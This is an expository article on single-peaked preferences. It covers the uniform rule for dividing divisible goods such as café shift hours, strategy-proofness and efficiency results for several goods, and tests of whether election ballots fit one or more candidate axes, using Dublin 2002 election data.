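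If the ideals add up to less than the total, the rule uses a common floor instead. With 18 hours to cover, the floor would be 5 and the shares 5, 5 and 8. In general, if W is the total and the p's are the ideals, person i gets

min(p_i, λ) if the ideals add up to at least W, and max(p_i, λ) if they add up to at most W,

where λ makes the shares add up to W.

With one good, a division is efficient exactly when it is *same-sided*, meaning that either nobody gets more than their ideal or nobody gets less. If Asha had more hours than she wanted and Carol had fewer, moving some of Asha's hours to Carol could benefit both. If nobody has more than their ideal, an extra hour for one person has to come from someone who wants to keep it.

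Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that the uniform rule is the only efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof rule for one good. Thomson's 2014 survey, *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences*, lists many other characterizations of the rule. For example, the uniform rule always picks the efficient division with the smallest variance.

Nobody gains by lying. For example, if Asha and Bruno report ideals of 2 and 5 hours, Carol can get any amount from 3.5 to 5 hours by varying her report, and reporting truthfully gives her 5, the closest to her ideal of 8. Each person's share is the median of their ideal and the two ends of the interval set by the others' reports. The equal share, here 4 hours, is always in this interval, because anyone who reports it as their ideal gets it. So the uniform rule never leaves anyone worse off than an equal split would.

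When there are joint limits on the shares, an efficient division need not be same-sided. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen 2026) discusses an example in which four partners divide 100 shares in a firm, and no two of them may hold more than 66 together. If their ideals are 10, 15, 35 and 40, the division 17, 17, 30, 36 is efficient, although two partners get too much and two get too little. For two to six people and limits that treat everyone alike, Chen proves that there is still only one efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof rule. It starts from equal shares and moves people towards their ideals as evenly as the limits allow. Whether the three conditions also determine a single rule for more than six people is an open question.

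### One good at a time

With several goods, the simplest approach is to apply the uniform rule to each good separately. Asha's ideal is 6 hours in the kitchen, Bruno's is 1 and Carol's is 2, which leaves three hours uncovered. The floor is 3 hours, so Asha gets 6 and Bruno and Carol get 3 each.

| | Ideal bundle | Bundle under the uniform rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| Bruno | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
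| Carol | (8, 2) | (5, 3) |

If the other two tell the truth, Carol can get from 3.5 to 5 hours at the till and from 3 to 5.5 in the kitchen. The hours she chooses in one job do not affect her options in the other, so her option set is a box. If she also tells the truth, she gets (5, 3), the corner of this box nearest to her ideal in both coordinates. By the box condition, she therefore cannot gain by lying, just as under a generalized median voter scheme.

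As in voting, this protection fails if Carol cares mainly about her total hours, because her best number of kitchen hours then depends on her till hours.

Preferences that satisfy the box condition can arise in markets with fixed prices, where the uniform rule first appeared. Morimoto, Serizawa and Ching (2010), in *A Characterization of the Uniform Rule with Several Commodities and Agents*, consider buyers whose demand for each good does not depend on the other goods or on how much money they have left. At a fixed price, each buyer has an ideal quantity of each good. If demand for a good exceeds supply, the uniform rule sets the same purchase limit for all buyers.

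Strategy-proof rules can exist under a weaker condition than single-peakedness. In *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness in a private goods allotment*, Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa (2025) give each person an entitlement, such as an equal share. They study strategy-proof, tops-only and same-sided rules under which nobody gets a bundle they like less than their entitlement. On rich enough domains, such rules exist only if preferences are single-peaked relative to the entitlements. If Carol's entitlement at the till is 4 hours and her ideal is 8, she must like amounts less and less from 8 down to 4, and she can't like anything below 4 more than 4 itself. She can rank the amounts below 4 among themselves in any order, and likewise the amounts above 8. If she reports truthfully, she always gets between 4 and 8 hours, so these other rankings never give her a reason to lie.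 Chatterji and Massó had found the same condition for voting rules, with a fixed vector in place of the entitlement.

### Gains from trade

The uniform rule is efficient for each good separately but can be inefficient for all of them together. Suppose only Asha and Bruno share the 12 till hours and 12 kitchen hours, and both have the ideal (9, 9). The uniform rule gives each of them (6, 6). Asha loses 1 point for each till hour she is away from her ideal and 3 for each kitchen hour. For Bruno these losses are reversed. Both preferences are additive with a single-peaked term for each job, so they meet the box condition.

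| | Asha's bundle | Asha's loss | Bruno's bundle | Bruno's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | (6, 6) | 3 + 9 = 12 | (6, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| After a swap of three hours | (3, 9) | 6 + 0 = 6 | (9, 3) | 0 + 6 = 6 |

Both of them prefer the swap. The box condition does not rank (3, 9) against (6, 6), because neither is in the box between the other and (9, 9), so it can't rule out such trades. With two coordinates, the coordinatewise median of an odd number of peaks is always efficient in voting, but division can be inefficient even with two people and two goods.

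Trades can also be worthwhile if one good is scarce and the other is in surplus. Someone who badly wants till hours might take on a colleague's unwanted kitchen hours in exchange for some of the colleague's till hours.

### Efficiency requires a dictator

A rule could include the swap, but only if Asha and Bruno reported how much they care about each job. Amorós (2002), in *Single-peaked preferences with several commodities*, proves that with two people and two or more goods, every strategy-proof and efficient rule is a dictatorship. One person gets their ideal bundle whatever the other reports, and the other gets the rest.

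The result follows from the theory of voting. With two people, Asha's bundle determines Bruno's, so they are in effect voting on a single vector, her bundle, as Morimoto and colleagues point out. Bruno's peak in this vote is what his ideal bundle would leave for her. An efficient rule must be unanimous, because when the two peaks coincide both people can have their ideal. By Border and Jordan's theorem, an efficient rule that is also strategy-proof therefore decides each job separately, using only the two people's ideal bundles.

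Suppose such a rule does not give Asha her ideal at the till or Bruno his ideal in the kitchen. It still chooses the same bundles if Asha cares almost only about the till and Bruno almost only about the kitchen. Both would gain if her till hours moved towards her ideal and his kitchen hours moved towards his. So if such a rule is efficient, it must always give Asha her ideal at the till or Bruno his ideal in the kitchen. Likewise, it must always give Asha her ideal in the kitchen or Bruno his ideal at the till.

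If their ideals clash in both jobs, only one of them can get their ideal in each job, so the same person must get it in both. Who wins in one job cannot depend on the ideals for the other. Since the same person always wins both, that person wins whatever the ideals are.

The conflict remains with more people if everyone must get a bundle at least as good as their entitlement. Chatterji and colleagues note that when preferences meet the box condition, no rule can guarantee this and also be strategy-proof and efficient.

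### Which axioms single out the uniform rule

Because efficiency is too strong a requirement, most research on several goods replaces it with same-sidedness for each good. Same-sidedness allows both people to receive the bundle (6, 6), because neither gets more than their ideal amount of either job.

Singling out the uniform rule requires some kind of fairness as well as same-sidedness. A rule is *envy-free* if nobody ever prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Amorós shows that, with two people, the uniform rule applied good by good is the only strategy-proof, same-sided and envy-free rule, and that a weak form of anonymity can replace envy-freeness. Adachi (2010), in *The uniform rule with several commodities*, proves the envy-free version for any number of people.

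With two people, the uniform rule is a vote on Asha's bundle. Her share of each good is the median of her ideal, what would be left if Bruno got his ideal, and half the total, which acts as a fixed phantom voter. Strategy-proofness would also allow other phantoms, such as one that gives Asha three quarters of any good that both want all of. Fairness adds the requirement that the two be treated alike, which puts the phantom at one half.

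Morimoto and colleagues use weaker conditions on efficiency and fairness, but also require the rule to be non-bossy. Here, a rule is *unanimous* if everyone gets their ideal bundle whenever the ideals add up exactly to the supply. It is *symmetric* if two people with the same preferences always get bundles they like equally. It is *non-bossy* if nobody can change another person's bundle without changing their own. When preferences are strictly convex and meet the box condition, the uniform rule is the only strategy-proof rule with these three properties, for any number of people.

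Morimoto and colleagues first show that such a rule must be same-sided. Suppose the till ideals add up to less than the supply, yet Asha gets 4 hours when she wants 6. Then somebody else, say Bruno, gets too many, such as 6 when he wants 5. When each other person switches to a preference whose ideal is the bundle they already have, strategy-proofness keeps that person's bundle the same and non-bossiness keeps everyone else's the same. Asha and Bruno then switch to preferences with a till ideal of 5 each and kitchen ideals equal to the hours they have, which Morimoto and colleagues choose so that neither person's bundle changes. The ideals now add up to the supply in both jobs, so unanimity requires Asha and Bruno to get 5 till hours each, but they still have 4 and 6.

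After establishing same-sidedness, the next step of the proof covers lists of preferences in which the ideal amounts add up to the supply for every good except one. Everyone must get their ideal amount of those goods, so the rule only has to divide the remaining good, and the one-good theory applies. The last part of the proof extends this to all lists of preferences.

### Rules that no other strategy-proof rule improves on

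Same-sidedness is convenient, but it isn't obvious why a café that can't have full efficiency should care about it. Another approach is to compare strategy-proof rules only with one another. One rule *dominates* another if, for every list of preferences, everyone likes their bundle under the first at least as much as the one under the second, and for some list someone likes it more. A strategy-proof rule is *undominated* if no other strategy-proof rule dominates it. Full efficiency is much harder to achieve because it requires comparing each outcome with every feasible division, including divisions that no strategy-proof rule could choose.

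No rule that uses only people's ideals dominates the uniform rule. A rule that did would have to give each person a bundle they like at least as much as their uniform bundle, however they weigh the goods. That bundle must therefore be in the box between their ideal and their uniform bundle. If a good is scarce, nobody then gets less of it than under the uniform rule, and since the total is fixed, nobody gets more either. The same reasoning works for a good in surplus, so the two rules are identical. A rule that improves on the uniform rule must therefore use information about how people trade one good against another.

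With two people, strategy-proofness rules out that kind of improvement too. Sasaki (2003), in *Limitation of Efficiency*, first proved that the uniform rule is undominated in this case. Anno (2008), in *Second Best Efficiency of Strategy-proof Allocation Rules*, shows the same for every strategy-proof and unanimous rule for two people. Anno also proves that the uniform rule is the only undominated strategy-proof rule that meets two conditions. Each person must get a bundle at least as good as an equal split, and a change in a person's preferences may change their own bundle only if it changes their ideal.

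The proof of the second result compares option sets. Under the uniform rule, Asha can get any amount of each good between half the total and what Bruno's ideal would leave for her. Suppose another rule with these properties let her get a bundle outside this box. Bruno's bundle would then lie outside the box between his ideal and an equal split, so someone with his ideal could prefer the equal split. Bruno would get the same bundle if he had that person's preferences, so the rule would break its guarantee. No rule with these properties therefore gives Asha or Bruno an option that the uniform rule doesn't, so the uniform rule is at least as good for both of them.

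An undominated rule can still be worse than another rule in some cases. Suppose Asha and Bruno both have the ideal (12, 0), so the uniform rule gives each of them (6, 6). Asha would rather do all the work than split it, while Bruno dislikes the kitchen so much that he would rather do none. Anno describes a rule that gives Asha all the hours when both prefer this to an equal split, and otherwise splits everything equally. Either of them can veto the change, so the rule is strategy-proof, and here both prefer it to the uniform rule. It does worse in most other cases, for example when their ideals are unequal and add up exactly to the supply. Anno and Sasaki (2013), in *Second-best efficiency of allocation rules*, prove that some undominated strategy-proof rules are at least as good as an equal split for everyone. Their methods, applied to Anno's rule, produce an undominated rule that is still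 better than the uniform rule in Asha and Bruno's case. A dictatorship is also undominated, so the property needs to be combined with a fairness condition.

Anno left open whether the results for two people extend to larger groups. Bonifacio answered this in a 2025 article, which is also the source of the earlier definition of betweenness for divisible goods. The article gives a sufficient condition for a strategy-proof rule to be undominated with any number of people, and a new characterization of the uniform rule in which being undominated is one of the axioms.

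The article's main examples of undominated rules are the *multidimensional sequential rules*, which can treat people unequally. They extend a family of rules for one good that Salvador Barberà, Matthew Jackson and Alejandro Neme introduced in 1997. A sequential rule starts from guaranteed amounts and adjusts them in steps when some people want less or more than their guarantee. Suppose Carol has seniority at the till, so she is guaranteed 6 hours, while Asha and Bruno are guaranteed 3 each. If Asha's ideal is 2 hours, Bruno's 5 and Carol's 8, Asha takes 2 and frees one. If the rule splits spare hours equally among those who want more, Bruno gets 3.5 and Carol 6.5.

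For one good, these are exactly the efficient and strategy-proof rules that are also *replacement monotonic*, meaning that if one person changes their report and gets at least as much as before, nobody else gets more. The simplest rules for several goods run a separate process for each, so Carol could have seniority at the till while the kitchen hours start from equal guarantees. Bonifacio proves that all multidimensional sequential rules are strategy-proof and undominated. The café can therefore reward seniority without adopting a rule that another strategy-proof rule would improve on for everyone, although staff may still be able to gain by swapping hours afterwards.

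## Testing whether observed rankings fit

Election candidates have no known coordinates, unlike the council's budgets, where everyone agrees that 20 thousand pounds lies between 10 and 30. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2009) gives the example of a candidate who is left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones. An analyst who sees only the ballots does not know which issues voters had in mind or where they placed each candidate, so the analyst has to test whether any arrangement of the candidates makes the ballots single-peaked. Conitzer knew of no study of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked even on one line.

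### Axes without a grid

*Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, 2013) replaces the ordered lists of values with *axes*, which are orderings of the candidates themselves. Given d axes, a ranking with favourite t is *d-dimensional single-peaked* if it places a above b whenever a lies strictly between t and b on every axis. A set of rankings is d-dimensional single-peaked if the same d axes work for all of them.

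This is the box condition for a grid on which most points are empty and no two candidates share a value in any coordinate. The study gives an example with five candidates and two axes, here with letters for their names:

- first axis: D, C, A, B, E
- second axis: A, B, D, E, C

B lies between A and E on both axes, and no other three candidates are arranged this way. A voter whose favourite is A must therefore prefer B to E, and a voter whose favourite is E must prefer B to A. Voters with any other favourite can rank the remaining candidates in any order. Of the 120 possible rankings, 96 fit these two axes, while only 16 fit any given single axis.

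The ranking D, C, A, E, B is one of the 96, although its last candidate, B, is not at the end of either axis. On a full grid, the last-ranked vector is always a corner.

### When a candidate withdraws

Suppose a voter ranks these candidates C, A, E, B, D. The ranking fits because the axes do not restrict voters whose favourite is C. If C withdraws, the voter's favourite becomes A, and ranking E above B violates the condition. A resident whose favourite package was unaffordable had the same problem.

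In this case, a different pair of axes would suit the four remaining candidates, but Elkind and colleagues give an example in which no pair does. The six candidates are a to f, and the ballots are all 120 rankings that put a first. One axis is a, b, c, d, e, f and the other is a, f, e, d, c, b. The five candidates other than a are in opposite orders on the two axes, so none of them is between a and another candidate on both, and all the ballots fit. If a withdraws, the ballots contain every ranking of the remaining five, and no two axes fit them all.

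To see why, list the five in the order of the first axis and write down each one's place on the second. In any row of five different numbers, some three, read from left to right, steadily rise or steadily fall. To prove this, give each number two scores, the length of the longest rising sequence that ends with it and the length of the longest falling one. No two numbers have the same pair of scores, because the later one has a larger rising score if it is higher and a larger falling score if it is lower. If no score were above 2, only four pairs would be possible, too few for five numbers. So some three candidates are in the same or opposite order on the two axes, and the middle one is between the others on both. One of the ballots ranks an outer candidate of the three first and the middle one last.

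Elkind and colleagues propose a variant, *hereditary* single-peakedness, that still holds when candidates withdraw. If b is between a and c on every axis, no voter may rank b below both a and c. This is Arrow's ban on valleys, and since it does not depend on which candidate is the voter's favourite, removing a candidate never creates a new requirement. On a full grid, the ban excludes every strict ranking, but here any ranking that follows one of the axes from end to end satisfies it. In the example with candidates A to E, the variant allows 80 rankings instead of 96.

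### Why more axes make the condition weaker

Adding an axis can only remove requirements, because a candidate then has to be in between on one more axis. Elkind and colleagues prove that any set of ballots over at most

2^(2^(d−1))

candidates fits some choice of d axes, and that this limit is exact. It is 2 candidates for one axis, 4 for two, 16 for three and 256 for four. Below the limit, it is possible to arrange the axes so that nobody is ever in between, and the condition then requires nothing.

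Two axes can fit the rankings of Arrow's three voters, whose majority preferences among disarmament, cold war and hot war form a cycle. With three or four candidates, a suitable pair of axes allows every ranking, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

Even when the axes restrict the rankings, the coordinatewise median may not be a candidate. If three voters' favourites are A, C and D in the first example, the median has C's first coordinate and D's second, and no candidate has both. A good fit therefore does not guarantee that voting rules that work on a full grid will work in a given election.

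Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2020), in *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph*, deal with a similar problem for networks of candidates. Any set of rankings is single-peaked on a network that links every candidate to every other, so they look for a network with as few links as possible. By the same reasoning, an analyst should prefer the smallest number of axes that fits the ballots.

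### Searching for the best axes

Checking whether all the ballots fit one axis is easy. Any candidate whom somebody ranks last must go at an end of the axis, so if there are more than two such candidates, no axis works. Otherwise the analyst sets them aside and repeats this with the rest, working inwards and using the ballots to decide which side each candidate goes on. Elkind and colleagues describe a version whose running time is proportional to the number of ballots times the number of candidates.

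In a large election, some ballots will almost certainly not fit, so Sui and colleagues look for the axis that fits the most ballots. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They use *branch and bound*, a search that discards groups of possibilities without examining each one:

1. Put one candidate at each end of an empty axis and keep filling it inwards, two candidates at a time.
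2. After each pair, count the ballots that could still fit. No way of completing the axis can fit more than this.
3. If the count is no higher than the number that the best complete axis so far fits, abandon this partial axis.

The search tries the most promising partial axes first, so it tends to find a good complete axis early and can then abandon most of the remaining partial axes.

The number of possible pairs of axes is roughly the square of the number of single axes. The search therefore takes the first axis from a limited list produced by the one-axis search and builds only the second, working from the outside in. It discards a ballot once the candidates already placed imply a requirement that the ballot violates. It also skips a pair of axes if swapping two neighbouring candidates would remove requirements without adding any. Because the search tries only some first axes, it may miss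 pairs that fit more ballots than the ones it finds.

### Two Dublin constituencies

Sui and colleagues applied these methods to two constituencies in the 2002 Irish general election, in which voters could rank as many candidates as they liked. Dublin West had 9 candidates and 29,989 ballots, and 3,800 of those ballots ranked every candidate. Dublin North had 12 candidates and 43,942 ballots, and 3,662 ranked every candidate. The main analysis uses only these complete rankings.

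The best single axis fits 109 ballots in Dublin West, or 2.9 per cent, and 14 in Dublin North, or 0.4 per cent. Each search took less than three seconds. When the researchers included incomplete ballots, the shares rose to about 6 and 6.5 per cent, because a candidate left off a ballot cannot violate the condition.

They then relaxed the one-axis condition in three ways.

- *Removing voters.* To make the rest single-peaked, they would have to remove 97.1 per cent of the ballots in Dublin West and 99.6 per cent in Dublin North.
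- *Using several separate axes.* Each voter has to fit at least one of them. Since no axis fits more than 109 ballots in Dublin West or 14 in Dublin North, the constituencies need at least 35 and 262 axes. The search, which adds one axis at a time, used 447 and 1,452.
- *Ignoring candidates.* Each ballot may leave out up to k candidates, and different ballots may leave out different ones. With a single axis, the search needed k to be 7 in Dublin West and 10 in Dublin North. This leaves two candidates on each ballot, so any ballot would fit.

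Combining the last two methods still required many axes, such as 31 in Dublin West with two candidates ignored.

Two axes together do much better. The table shows the share of ballots that fit the best pair the search found and, for comparison, the share of all possible rankings that fit a pair of axes chosen without looking at any ballots.

| Candidates each ballot may ignore | Dublin West ballots | All rankings of 9 candidates | Dublin North ballots | All rankings of 12 candidates |
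|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | 22% | 47.3% | 4% |
| 1 | 93.5% | at least 76% | 80.5% | at least 35% |
| 2 | 99.7% | at least 99% | 93.8% | at least 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | at least 99.7% |

The comparison pair for nine candidates splits them into groups of five and four. The first axis lists the five and then the four. The second swaps the two groups but keeps the order inside each. If three candidates come from both groups, the two axes put different candidates in the middle. A ballot therefore fits if it is single-peaked within its favourite's group, which is true of 2 in 9 rankings. If we can ignore three candidates on each ballot, we can reduce the favourite's group to two, so every ranking fits. For twelve candidates, the pair uses two groups of six.

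Sui and colleagues conclude that two axes explain these ballots far better than one. The figures for exact fits support this because they are well above the comparison figures, although another pair of axes might fit more of the possible rankings. The near-perfect fits obtained by ignoring two or three candidates are much weaker evidence, because almost any ballots would produce them. With three axes, every ballot in both constituencies would fit exactly, because neither had more than 16 candidates.

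The exact fits may also partly reflect the popularity of a few candidates. Suppose one axis lists a, b and then everyone else, and the other lists b, a and then everyone else in reverse order. Every ballot that ranks a or b first fits these axes, whatever the rest of the ranking. If a and b are the two candidates with the most first choices, the share of ballots that fits the best pair of axes is therefore at least their combined share of first choices, even if voters rank the others at random. The hereditary variant would be a stricter test, because on these axes it also requires each ballot to be single-peaked over the other candidates.

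### The difficulty of finding the axes

In 2022, Elkind and colleagues listed as an open problem how hard it is to decide whether a set of ballots fits two or more axes, under either version of the condition. No later proof appears to have settled it. A computer can easily check a proposed set of axes by going through the candidates three at a time, so any difficulty lies in finding the axes. Sui and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-complete for two axes when some ballots or candidates may be left out.

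*On the Complexity of Constructive Control under Nearly Single-Peaked Preferences* (2020) gives a fast method for a related problem, deciding whether every voter fits at least one of two separate axes. The method assigns each ballot to an axis by solving a logic puzzle in which conflicting ballots must go on different axes. With three or more axes, deciding whether every voter fits is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems).

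Peters (2016), in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether voters could be ranking candidates by straight-line distance in a space of two or more dimensions. In some cases, even writing down positions that fit the rankings takes exponentially many digits.

Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, show that even the one-axis test is NP-complete if ballots can leave any pairs of candidates unranked. The test takes polynomial time if voters rank everyone but may have ties, for example if all the candidates they leave out count as tied for last.

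### Whether voters think in these dimensions

Even when ballots fit two axes, the axes are only orderings of names. To interpret one as economic policy, an analyst would need other evidence, such as the candidates' manifestos. Sui and colleagues also note that two axes predict less than one, because they allow many more rankings. To test predictions, an analyst could find the axes from half the ballots and check whether they fit the other half better than axes that place the popular candidates as above.

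Voters who think in two dimensions may fail the test even on the true axes. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which a voter ranks candidates by straight-line distance from an ideal point at (0, 9). Candidate a is at (0, 0), b at (9, 1) and c at (10, 10). The voter ranks a first, at a distance of 9, then c at about 10 and b at about 12. But b is between a and c in both coordinates, so the condition requires a voter whose favourite is a to prefer b to c. The ranking fails because the test uses the favourite candidate as the voter's ideal point, and the real ideal point is not on the ballot. It is unknown whether voters of this kind always fit some other set of axes.

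When the coordinates and the peak are known, researchers can test the box condition directly. Amster and colleagues did this in another of their Israeli polls, about dividing a budget among three items. Participants compared pairs of divisions in which one was at least as close to their ideal as the other on every item and closer on at least one. Of 87 people who passed the attention checks, 66 always chose the closer division, and 79 did so at least 90 per cent of the time. Results were similar with four or five items, although a few participants were less consistent.

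These figures depend on which pairs the researchers chose. Star-shapedness is a weaker condition than the box condition, yet only 40 of 84 people were fully consistent in a separate poll that tested it. The pairs in that poll usually differed on all three items, while those in the box poll differed only in how they split money between two items. People who were consistent on one set of questions might therefore still violate the box condition on other comparisons.
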